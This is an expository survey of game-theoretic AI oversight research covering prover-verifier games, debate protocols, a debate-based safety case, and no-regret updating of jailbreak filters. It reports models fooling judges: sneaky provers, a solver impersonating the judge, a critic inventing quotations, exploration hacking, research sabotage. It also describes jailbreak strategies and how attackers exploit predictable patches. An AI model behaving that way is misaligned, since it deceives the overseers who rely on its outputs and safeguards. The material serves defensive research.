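*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., OpenAI, 2024) extended the game to language models. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since the task was grade-school mathematics and the models came from the GPT-4 family. In this version, the verifier reads a worked solution and scores how likely the final answer is to be right, rather than answering the question itself.

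One prover model plays two roles, depending on its instructions. The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover earns one for incorrect solutions that convince it. Completeness now means that the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution. Assuming the provers can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions, Kirchner and colleagues prove that both properties hold if and only if the game is at a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium.

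They acknowledge that language models are random and can represent only some of those functions, and that no known method is guaranteed to find the equilibrium efficiently. In practice, they trained a new verifier each round on solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, then trained a new prover against that verifier. The verifier therefore responds to past provers, whereas a Stackelberg leader anticipates the next one. Keeping solutions from every earlier round in the data should at least discourage the endless cycling of game one.

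The reward also departed from the theorem. Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that fitted the theorem's assumptions fairly closely, but it worked worse. They suspect that the two provers quickly settled into recognisably different styles, so the verifier could learn to spot the sneaky style without checking the mathematics. The reward that worked better gave a flat penalty to every solution with a below-average score, even if the solution did what the prover's role required.

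To test the verifiers, the researchers froze them and trained new sneaky provers against them from scratch. Successful attacks took more and more training as the rounds progressed. After the first round, no attack beat verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's power remained exploitable until the fifth and last round. Much smaller verifiers made training unstable, and verifiers as large as the prover did not become more robust.

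Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether solutions that a small model can check are easier for people to check. They gave 75 paid raters 45 seconds per solution and collected about 16,000 judgments. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), raters made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only for correct answers as on those from less heavily trained models. Solutions from the final helpful prover were about as easy to judge as those from the starting model, and were correct much more often. But the game achieved only half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax.

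The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. Raters became worse at spotting the errors in later rounds, which may mean that flaws too subtle for a small model are also harder for people to find. But that result comes from a pilot in which ten raters judged the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue could have affected it. Both studies tested only whether people can judge particular solutions. A test of soundness would require attacking the raters as hard as the frozen verifiers were attacked.

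### What if the verifier may sometimes err?

Perfect soundness is also limiting in theory, because a protocol that never accepts a false claim can handle only problems in NP, those whose yes answers have short proofs. If the verifier can ask questions and may err with some probability, interactive proofs can handle every problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is far larger.

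Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that the equivalence in Anil and colleagues' game breaks down once errors are allowed. They call a protocol valid if $\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s<1$, where $\epsilon_c$ is the highest chance of rejecting any true claim and $\epsilon_s$ the highest chance of accepting any false one. In their counterexample, a valid protocol isn't an equilibrium because the prover can fool the verifier more often and still stay within the permitted error. (The half of the example meant to show that an equilibrium can be invalid contains a slip, since the prover would do better with another of its listed strategies.)

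Average losses are part of the problem. Suppose that 99% of the programs submitted to a verifier are correct. Accepting everything gives an error rate of 1%, which beats a protocol that misjudges 10% of correct programs and 10% of buggy ones, although only the second can tell them apart. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore use worst-case errors:

$$\mathcal{L}_v=\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s,\qquad \mathcal{L}_p=\epsilon_c-\epsilon_s.$$

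They prove that a protocol is valid exactly when it is an approximate verifier-leading equilibrium of this game. The approximation is loose, since a valid protocol must accept every correct program but may also accept up to 90% of attempts to pass off any given buggy one. Repeating the check 50 times with fresh randomness, and accepting only if every check passes, would cut that 90% to about 0.5%. Repetition doesn't help with a buggy program that passes every time, and a neural network's blind spots may well let such programs through.

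Hammond and Adam-Day suggest approaching a leader's equilibrium by having the prover learn much faster than the verifier, so that the verifier always faces something close to a best response. Anil and colleagues did the reverse in the certificate game, updating the verifier five times for each prover update, which made the frozen test even more necessary.

In their main experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day used GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. The buggy programs differed from correct ones by a median of seven characters. Letting the verifier question one or two provers raised accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Part of this advantage came from a training problem that made the lone verifier reject too often, and its accuracy rose sharply once they fixed the problem. As a rough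 measure of blind spots, they also counted the programs that a verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. Most of the protocols had fewer blind spots than the lone verifier, and the two-prover version had the fewest. But these attempts used the provers from training, so the results are weak evidence of how the finished verifier would do against a new prover trained to beat it.

### Solving first, explaining afterwards

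The legibility tax may be avoidable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) followed a suggestion by Kirchner and colleagues to separate solving from explaining. They first train a solver only for correct answers and freeze it. A translator then rewrites the solver's solutions in a form that a small verifier can check, while a sneaky translator writes convincing solutions with wrong answers. At an equilibrium where the verifier commits first, the translator keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts the translated solution exactly when that answer is correct.

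| Model | Accuracy on grade-school mathematics |
| --- | --- |
| Untrained | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator loses almost no accuracy, which is unsurprising because it is rewarded for copying the answer. The ordinary game did much worse here than in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, where its accuracy was 60%, compared with 80% for correctness-only training. Kim and Lee suggest that this is because their prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people find the translations easier to check, so they have shown that the loss of accuracy can be avoided but not that the proofs remain legible.

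The proof assumes that the verifier could classify solutions perfectly. A small model can't do this; if it could, the translator would be unnecessary. The proof would also work with a verifier that accepted only solutions in some easily checked format, provided that every correct answer has such a solution and no wrong answer does.

For some tasks a developer can write such a verifier by hand. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier work on Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed, manually specified verifier questions the trained model about each answer. The verifier has to be sound against every prover, while the model's success in convincing it is only measured on average over questions. This division is sensible for a verifier that commits first, because the user loses only one answer when the model fails to prove it correct, but every later prover can exploit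 an unsound verifier.

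## Debate between two models

A developer can write a verifier by hand only where there is a precise test of correctness. Whether a contract is fair or a research plan is sensible depends on human judgment, and the material may be too long for a person to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests using a second model to find flaws in a model's answer. Two models see the same question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most useful true information. Each model tries to maximise its chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum. After training, a developer can leave out the debate and use only the answer.

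Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hoped that, if this is true, both models would try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, and self-play would find something close to one. Go encouraged them because a novice can judge a game between superhuman players by counting the score. KataGo's ring weakness, discovered four years later, makes Go a less encouraging precedent.

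### What optimal play would settle

Suppose two models debate how many primes there are below 1,000. The answer is 168, with 95 in the lower half of the range and 73 in the upper half. If the first debater claims 169, its counts for the two halves must add up to 169, so at least one of them is wrong. The opponent points to a wrong half, the first debater splits that half's count in two, and so on. After ten rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. An optimal opponent always finds a wrong half, so the first debater can win only by giving the right total.

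Irving and colleagues prove a general version. For every problem in PSPACE, optimal play in a debate gives the right answer with a suitable fast judge, whereas the same kind of judge reading a single model's argument could handle only NP. Each debate stays short because it follows one line of argument through a tree that may be exponentially large. Irving and colleagues present this result as an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. Their one experiment used handwritten digits and a classifier that was given only six pixels. Having two agents compete to convince the classifier raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

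### Flaws that neither debater can find

The opponent in the prime-counting game has to identify which half is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) gives an example where the opponent can't do this. The example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. A fast test shows that the number is composite, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and argues that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can tell that one of these statements is false, but would have to make progress on factoring RSA-2048 to say which.

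Guessing doesn't help the opponent, because each round only halves the range of possible factors and reaching a single candidate takes about 1,000 rounds. An opponent who guesses each time stays on the right path with probability about $2^{-1000}$, so in nearly every debate the judge ends up checking a true statement and the liar wins.

The honest side can offer a proof that the fast test works. The liar can reply that the proof must contain an error, without being able to say where. The judge then sees two complicated arguments, and almost every spot check of either finds no error. Barnes and Christiano call arguments like the liar's obfuscated. They think a judge could learn to distrust claims that amount to factoring, so this example wouldn't fool anyone for long. Their worry came from debates between people about physics problems, in which dishonest debaters could build obfuscated arguments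 for every question studied.

An optimal opponent would still defeat the lie, because with unbounded computation it could factor the number. But developers cannot train such an opponent, so the equilibrium between unbounded players guarantees very little about the models that training produces. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers with short proofs that a randomised checker could verify. In practice, the judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it.

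Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, solve the problem for arguments that a debater can write out in full. One debater produces the entire argument in steps that a person could judge, the other names a step it considers wrong, and the human checks only that step. The honest side then always has a winning strategy that takes little more work than solving the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is. (When human judgments are noisy, the protocol also needs the final answer to be insensitive to small shifts in them.)

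The drawback is that the argument has to be written out. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a version that people can judge may be far longer than one another AI could judge, and too long to produce. If the length grew quadratically, for instance, a 10,000-step argument would become 100 million steps long. A protocol that explores only part of the argument avoids this problem but has to deal with obfuscation again.

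### Asking for probabilities instead of objections

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, one model, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The second debater, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. A debate runs as follows, where $d$ is the number of levels of subclaims and $\rho$ is a number explained below.

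1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and the prover earns $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into $q$ subclaims, and a rule that both sides accepted in advance determines the truth of the claim from the truth of the subclaims.
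3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over the answers to the subclaims. A random draw from this distribution, passed through the rule, makes the claim true or false.
4. The prover collects a reward if the estimator has been inconsistent in the direction that the prover named.
5. The prover picks one subclaim. The estimator's probability for it carries over, and steps 2 to 5 repeat one level down.
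6. At the bottom, a human judges the remaining subclaim, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

The reward at level $k$ is

$$\rho^{-k}\,s_k\,(m_k-\hat p_k),$$

where $\hat p_k$ is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, $m_k$ is 1 if the draw or the human makes the claim true and 0 otherwise, and $s_k$ is $1$, $-1$ or $0$ for "too low", "too high" or "about right". Whatever the prover earns, the estimator loses. The stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ at each level down, so a contradiction that comes out late outweighs anything the estimator gained earlier.

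In one example, the claim is that more than half of 12 studies support a drug, which is true because eight do. The claim has a single level of subclaims, with one subclaim for each study, and $\rho = 4$. If the estimator is honest, the prover earns $1/16$, or 0.0625. If the estimator instead gives the claim a probability of only 0.3, the prover's first reward falls to about 0.019, so the estimator loses 0.044 less. The prover replies that 0.3 is too low.

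If the estimator now reports accurately on the studies, the claim comes out true in the draw and the prover earns $(1-0.3)/4 = 0.175$. To stay consistent instead, the estimator must give a distribution in which the majority fails 70% of the time. The least conspicuous way is to have two randomly chosen supporting studies fail together, which still lowers the probability of each supporting study to 0.825. The prover picks one, the human confirms that the study supports the drug, and the prover earns $1-0.825 = 0.175$. In both cases, the estimator loses much more from the lie than it saved.

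This works because the majority is lost only if at least two studies fail. If 51 of 101 studies supported the drug, one failure would be enough, and the estimator could gain from lying by lowering each supporting study's probability by just 0.014 to hide the lie. The paper therefore requires $\rho$-stability, which means that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\delta$, the main claim's answer changes with probability at most $\rho\delta$, however the subclaim changes are correlated. The 12-study argument has $\rho = 4$ and the 101-study argument has $\rho = 51$.

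An earlier preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error. The July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim without conditioning on the others.

Obfuscation no longer gives a lying prover an advantage. Suppose the prover splits the claim that RSA-2048 is prime into ten subclaims, each stating that a different range contains no factor. Exactly one subclaim is false, but nobody can tell which. The estimator treats each as equally likely to be the false one, so it assigns each a 0.9 probability of being true. The prover picks a subclaim and claims that 0.9 is too low. If the debate ends there, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so its average gain is zero.

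But an estimator can use the same strategy against a true claim about a real prime, because an argument that needs all $q$ of its steps to hold has $\rho = q$. The protocol rejects such arguments whether or not they are correct. An honest prover needs only one stable argument to win, but it has to find one. Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, so the paper suggests sending them to a proof checker and keeping debate for questions that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

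### What the theorems guarantee

Completeness is the guarantee for an honest prover. Suppose a prover knows the answers to all the subclaims in its argument for all but a fraction $\gamma$ of questions, and the argument is also $\rho$-stable for all but a fraction $\gamma$. Then there is a prover whose expected payoff is at least $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ on at least a fraction $1-2\gamma$ of questions, however powerful the estimator is.

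Soundness concerns any prover, including one with unstable or obfuscated arguments. For every prover there is an estimator, not too much larger, that holds the prover's average payoff to

$$\mathbb{E}[V]\le\frac{\Pr[\text{prover's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $V$ is the payoff and $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as the estimator grows.

Theorem 6.2 combines these results to show that in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader, the prover's answers are right with probability greater than $1-5\epsilon$. By completeness, the prover could have earned nearly $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ by being honest, so its equilibrium payoff can't be much lower. By soundness, a prover that is wrong on a share $\gamma$ of questions earns at most about $(1-\gamma)\rho^{-(d+1)}$ against a good estimator. Both bounds can hold only if $\gamma$ is small. Of the $5\epsilon$, $2\epsilon$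 comes from the exceptional questions, $\epsilon$ from the estimator's margin, and $2\epsilon$ from the players' distance from exact equilibrium.

Those three allowances are tiny in absolute terms. With $\rho=4$, five levels of subclaims and $\epsilon=0.02$, which guarantees that more than 90% of answers are right, the honest payoff is $1/4096$, and each player has to be within about five millionths of its best achievable payoff. Stability and the prover's knowledge of the subclaims may each fail on no more than about one question in 200,000. The estimator's size also grows in proportion to $2^{3q}$, a factor of about 69 billion for an argument with 12 subclaims per step. Because $q$ is a constant in the theorem, this factor doesn't affect the claims about how the required resources grow with the size of the question, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to build the estimator.

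### Why the estimator moves second

An honest prover does well against every estimator, so it loses nothing by committing to its strategy first. The estimator has no strategy that works as well against every prover. The soundness proof constructs an estimator for one fixed prover. Whenever that prover could use a test to tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth, a no-regret algorithm adjusts the probabilities to defeat the test. This repeats until no such test is left, and the choice of algorithm limits how many adjustments are necessary. A different prover might have a test that the finished estimator fails, so the estimator has to come second.

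In prover-verifier games the verifier led because the developer meant to keep it. In debate the developer keeps the prover and uses the estimator to train it, so the prover leads. The practical advice is again to let the follower learn faster. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always learns from an estimator whose play is close to a best response.

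The proof shows that a suitable estimator of moderate size exists. Its procedure for constructing one can't be run, because the adjustments compare the estimator's probabilities with the true answers, which nobody has. Ordinary training has to find such an estimator by other means, and the proof doesn't show that it will succeed.

### Can a developer read success off the payoff?

According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a developer can use the prover's expected payoff to tell whether training has succeeded. This test would be very useful because it requires no answer key, but it has two problems.

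The first is noise. With $\rho=4$ and five levels, the developer must detect an average payoff of $1/4096$ when payoffs can vary by about 1 from one debate to the next. The error in an average over $N$ debates is then about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so reducing it to the size of the honest payoff takes $4096^2$, or about 17 million, debates. Distinguishing a prover that is always right from one that is right 90% of the time takes about 100 times as many. These figures are for the worst case. Far fewer debates are enough when the estimator is confident and correct at every level, because the payoff then hardly varies. According to the paper, a useful training signal should appear after roughly $\rho^d$ debates, about 1,000 here, which is reasonable if most payoffs are close to zero and a few are large.

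The second problem would remain even with unlimited data. Soundness limits a dishonest prover's payoff only against a good estimator. Suppose the estimator shares the prover's misconceptions and is certain of the same wrong answer, as could easily happen with two copies of one model. The prover receives $1/4096$ at the start, reports "about right" at every level, and gains and loses nothing after that. It finishes with exactly the payoff that completeness guarantees an honest prover, even though every answer may be wrong.

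The payoff is therefore informative only with evidence that the estimator is close to a best response. A developer can look for this evidence by freezing the prover and continuing to train the estimator. If the payoff falls, the earlier figure meant little. If it doesn't, either the prover is honest or the search was too weak. Timbers and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when their trained opponent failed to beat a mediocre chess program.

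### A protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty for the same class of stable problems. The first debater, Alice, again splits her claim into subclaims, but now she states an answer to each. The second, Bob, computes how sensitive the main claim is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds $\rho$, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues from that subclaim until a human judges the final one.

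Suppose Alice says that eight of the 12 studies support the drug when no more than six do. At least two of her eight are false, so if Bob picks one of the eight at random, he picks a false one at least a quarter of the time. In general, when a claim is false, Bob picks a false claim supporting it with probability at least $1/\rho$, so over $d$ levels he catches the lie with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho=4$ and five levels, that probability is at least 1 in 1,024, and about 4,700 runs are enough to expose a lie with 99% probability.

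Honesty is now a dominant strategy for both players, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does, so it doesn't matter who commits first. The guarantee also holds for each question, while Theorem 6.2 covers only the average over a distribution. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so a single loss means that her answer was wrong or her argument was unstable. This is much easier to interpret than a tiny average payoff.

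That last advantage depends on consistent judges. If human raters make random errors on 1% of the final questions, an honest Alice loses about 1% of her runs. Even with error-free raters, the protocol guarantees only that a liar loses about 0.1% of runs, so at this error rate a single loss doesn't show that Alice lied.

Bob needs no insight into the subject, because he only solves a standard optimisation problem and draws a random number. Li and colleagues prove that a cleverer opponent could not reduce the number of human judgments needed, as long as the protocol can only query human judgment as a black box. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least $0.9\rho^d$ judgments, even with an honest Bob's help and a view of the whole argument. This confirms much of what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020. Without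 further assumptions, debate works only for arguments in which random checks have a fair chance of finding a flaw.

### From equilibrium to deployment

A theorem about equilibrium covers only part of what a developer has to show before using a model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rest. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre.

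The case has four parts: training has come close to a global equilibrium, the model is mostly honest at such an equilibrium, it stays that way in use, and the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. The debate theorems address the second part, but even there, Buhl and colleagues expect the quality of human judgments to be one of the hardest things to establish. Random errors should average out over training, but the model would learn to exploit a bias that all the judges share.

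A flat reward curve is not enough to show convergence, because rewards also level off at a local equilibrium, or when a model avoids trying strategies that would earn more, which is called exploration hacking. For instance, a model might never use a strong counterargument, to keep training from reinforcing it. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that no large reward remains unexplored, but admit that nobody knows how to get it reliably. They suggest, among other things, holding the prover constant and training its opponent further, which a developer would also need to do before trusting the payoff.

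One proposal for keeping the model honest in use is to never stop training it. The developers would use debate to evaluate every action the model takes and retrain it at short intervals with the same rewards. A separate version of the model would examine each finished paper in several debates, and the developers would use the paper only if it passed all of them. A model that behaved well only during training would have less opportunity to misbehave, but it could still do damage before the next update.

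The last part of the argument is that the setting can tolerate that damage. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, then argue that successful sabotage would take more bad actions than the error rate allows. A hypothetical agent that takes 1,000 actions per run with a 1% error rate makes ten bad ones per run on average, which is acceptable if sabotage needs 100. But the average doesn't limit the errors in any single run, since an agent that is perfect in 99 runs and malicious throughout the hundredth also has a 1% error rate. The argument therefore depends heavily on debate catching such a run while it is under way, and Buhl and colleagues say the case isn't strong with current techniques.

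### Does training lead to honest play?

In the most informative experiment so far, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as a frozen judge. In the baseline, the judge scored the model's solutions. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution, and the critic's reward was one minus the solver's. Neither version used the correct answers in training, so the researchers could use them to see when the judge was being fooled.

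In the baseline, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Well before the halfway point of training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than the baseline's, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, while a model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

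Kenton and colleagues also checked for convergence by playing solvers and critics against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Both sides seemed to stop improving by about 40% of the way through, and they showed no clear sign of the cycling that alternating best responses produce in game one. This is a better test than checking for a steady win rate, which can stay the same while both players change together. But the opponents all came from the same run, as in KataGo's self-play, so an adversary trained from scratch against the frozen solver would be a stronger test.

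The models' learned behavior doesn't look much like the honest equilibrium that Irving and colleagues hoped for. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out real gaps, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. This isn't surprising, because the critic gets no reward for admitting that a solution is right and might get some for bluffing, unless the judge catches every bluff.

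When critiques had no length limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing very long ones. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues believe that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They report that a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues also improved the solver's accuracy while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

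Letting the solver reply to the critic raised the weaker judge's accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge had reached without the reply. But the critic's difficulty in persuading a judge of the truth may be a more basic obstacle. In a separate test with access to the correct answers, the critic learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately, yet it was slow to learn how to convince the judge that they were wrong.

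None of this tests Theorem 6.2 directly. The DeepMind debates had no subclaims or probability estimates. The solver and critic shared one set of weights, and each got roughly half of every training batch, so the critic had no chance to learn faster than the solver. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes experiments to test the theorem but reports none.

Results with untrained debaters suggest that how well debate works depends largely on the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. People may be better at this than small models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) draws this contrast from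 debates in which the debaters were told to win and were not allowed to concede.

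## Updating a safeguard after each attack: no-regret learning and correlated equilibrium

Buhl and colleagues' safety case would keep a debate-trained model honest by continuing to train it indefinitely. Developers already do something similar with the filters around chatbots, updating them whenever they find that an attack has got through. The filter may be far from an equilibrium on any given day. With no-regret learning, however, the safeguard fails at most slightly more often over many rounds than the best single rule the developer could have kept in place throughout.

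### Patching after a single example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a safeguard adapts when its developer has seen only a few successful attacks. The safeguard was a small language model, Llama Guard 2, that checked each prompt before GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B answered it. The attacks used six strategies, including PAIR, ciphers, and a method that leads up to a forbidden topic over several turns. For each strategy, another language model made 1,000 attempts to imitate the observed examples with other harmful requests. The researchers compared five ways of using the examples and imitations.

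Fine-tuning the filter on the imitations worked best. With one example of each attack strategy, it cut attack success by an average of 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds, and by 93.6% on variants it had not been trained on, such as Morse code after training on other ciphers. Filtering prompts with automatically written text patterns also worked well on known kinds of attack, but much worse on variants. Without the imitations, about 12% of attacks got past the fine-tuned filter, compared with 1.3% when it trained on the full set. Refusals of ordinary prompts barely rose, partly because the researchers adjusted the filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate steady.

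These results are impressive, but the researchers prepared the test attacks in advance, so nobody was searching for a way past the updated filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method may design attacks around it. The benchmark also does not measure the time between an attack's first success and the patch. If a new attack appears every week and each patch takes two days, attackers have a working method two days in seven, even if every patch works.

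Later work has taken up the same approach. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a widely used filter on 300 disguised prompts of three kinds and concluded that filters need continual updates. In *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), attacks on Gemini 3 Flash arrived in batches of 20. The defence started with no rules and wrote some after the first batch. From the second batch on, attack success was close to zero for all four methods, while the undefended model stayed vulnerable. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) used an attacker that keeps rewriting its prompt. As the attack went on, the model's answers stayed closer to refusals than to harmful responses, whereas under an earlier defence the refusals gradually weakened.

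According to *Rapid Poison*, rapid response is also part of Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it applies to its more capable models. These experiments don't show how a safeguard would do against every possible sequence of attacks, including one chosen by someone who watches the patches, but there is an algorithm with that kind of guarantee.

### The Hedge algorithm

Suppose the developer has $K$ candidate rules, each a complete way of configuring the filter. In round $t$, rule $i$ has a loss $\ell_t(i)$ between 0 and 1. It might be 1 for admitting a harmful prompt or blocking a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. The Hedge algorithm, as *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) sets it out, works like this:

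1. Give every rule a weight of 1.
2. In each round, draw a rule with probability proportional to its weight, and use it.
3. After the round, multiply each rule's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}$, where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning, and go back to step 2.

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire proved a bound on Hedge's regret, which *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) restates. With $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln K/T}$, the average regret over $T$ rounds is at most

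$$R_T\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2T}}.$$

For 100 rules and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.015. The learning speed is about 0.06, so each failure reduces a rule's weight by roughly 6%.

The proof follows the total weight of all the rules. If Hedge's expected loss in a round is $L_t$, the total shrinks in that round by a factor of at most $e^{-\eta L_t+\eta^2/8}$. It starts at $K$ and can never fall below the weight of the best rule, which is $e^{-\eta L^*}$ if that rule's total loss is $L^*$. Taking logarithms gives

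$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t-L^*\le\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8},$$

and the chosen $\eta$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible. A textbook, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), has a simpler analysis whose bound is twice as large, or 0.030 in the example. The guarantee needs no assumption about how the attacker behaves, and *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on its rate in the worst case.

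If the best fixed rule fails 20% of the time, Hedge fails at most 21.5% of the time. If every rule on the list fails 90% of the time, Hedge fails 90% of the time too, and its regret is zero. So the bound is only as reassuring as the list of rules. (The maze-solving agents' minimax regret is a different measure.)

### What the developer has to supply

Hedge needs the loss of every rule in every round, even the rules it didn't use. A developer can calculate these losses by running each logged prompt through all 100 rules, but someone or something has to decide which prompts were harmful. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise harmful outputs afterwards. If an attack goes unnoticed, Hedge records no loss for the rules that let it through and may even choose those rules more often.

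The draw also has to stay hidden from the attacker. Suppose there are two attacks and two patches, each of which stops one attack and admits the other. If the developer always installs the patch with the better record, an attacker who can predict the choice will send the attack that patch admits and succeed every time. Yet one of the two patches would have failed at most half the time if left in place, because each attack beats only one of them. Any predictable update rule has this problem, which is why Hedge draws at random. A rapid-response filter can avoid it by learning to stop both attacks, as long as this doesn't make it block too many harmless prompts.

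The bound is also too loose to be of much use until many rounds have passed. With 100 rules, it is still 0.15 after 100 rounds. If a round is a weekly patch, 10,000 rounds take 192 years. If a round is a single query, a popular chatbot reaches 10,000 quickly, but the developer needs a verdict on each one. The number of rules matters much less. Going from 100 rules to a million raises the 10,000-round bound only from 0.015 to 0.026.

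The standard guarantee also assumes a fixed list of candidate patches, whereas rapid response adds new ones after each attack. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) deals with growing lists, but no bound of this kind can count the learner's failure to use a patch that nobody had yet thought of.

Finally, an average regret of 0.015 over 10,000 rounds allows about 150 more failures than the best rule would have had. This is tolerable if each failure is a rude joke, but not if a single harmful output can do great damage. Peng and colleagues consider rapid response inadequate on its own in the latter case.

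### The average is safe, the last checkpoint may not be

If the attacker also learns without regret, the history of play approaches an equilibrium. To see which kind, take the pair of moves from each round and draw one of these pairs at random. The draw has a joint distribution $P$. For the row player, the average gain from having used some fixed move $r'$ in every round is

$$\sum_{r,c}P(r,c)\left[u_1(r',c)-u_1(r,c)\right].$$

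For the best choice of $r'$, this is the player's regret. If no player has positive regret, $P$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The concept is looser than correlated equilibrium because a player must decide whether to disobey the mediator before hearing the recommendation.

In a two-player zero-sum game, this is enough to give the defender a minimax strategy. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the two players' average strategies, $\bar L$ the average loss, $v$ the value of the game, and $\varepsilon_D$ and $\varepsilon_A$ upper bounds on the defender's and attacker's average regret. Then

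$$\max_y L(\bar x,y)-\varepsilon_A\;\le\;\bar L\;\le\;\min_x L(x,\bar y)+\varepsilon_D\;\le\;v+\varepsilon_D,$$

so the exploitability of the average defence is at most $\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_D$. In game one, with two filters and two attacks, 10,000 rounds of Hedge on both sides keep each regret below 0.006. The worst case of the average defence is therefore at most 0.352, compared with the minimax value of 0.34.

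The defence in use at a given moment can be worse than the average. Suppose both players start game one at even odds, and each updates against the other's current mix. When the defender relies too much on filter 1, the attacker drifts towards attack 2, then the defender drifts towards filter 2, and so on. The two mixes circle the equilibrium in a slowly widening loop. By the end of the 10,000 rounds, the weight on filter 1 swings between about 25% and 57%. Its average is close to the equilibrium value of 40%, but a developer who stops at the top of a swing deploys a mix with a worst case of 0.44.

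A developer could instead draw a saved checkpoint at random for each query, but this is expensive and gives little protection against retries.

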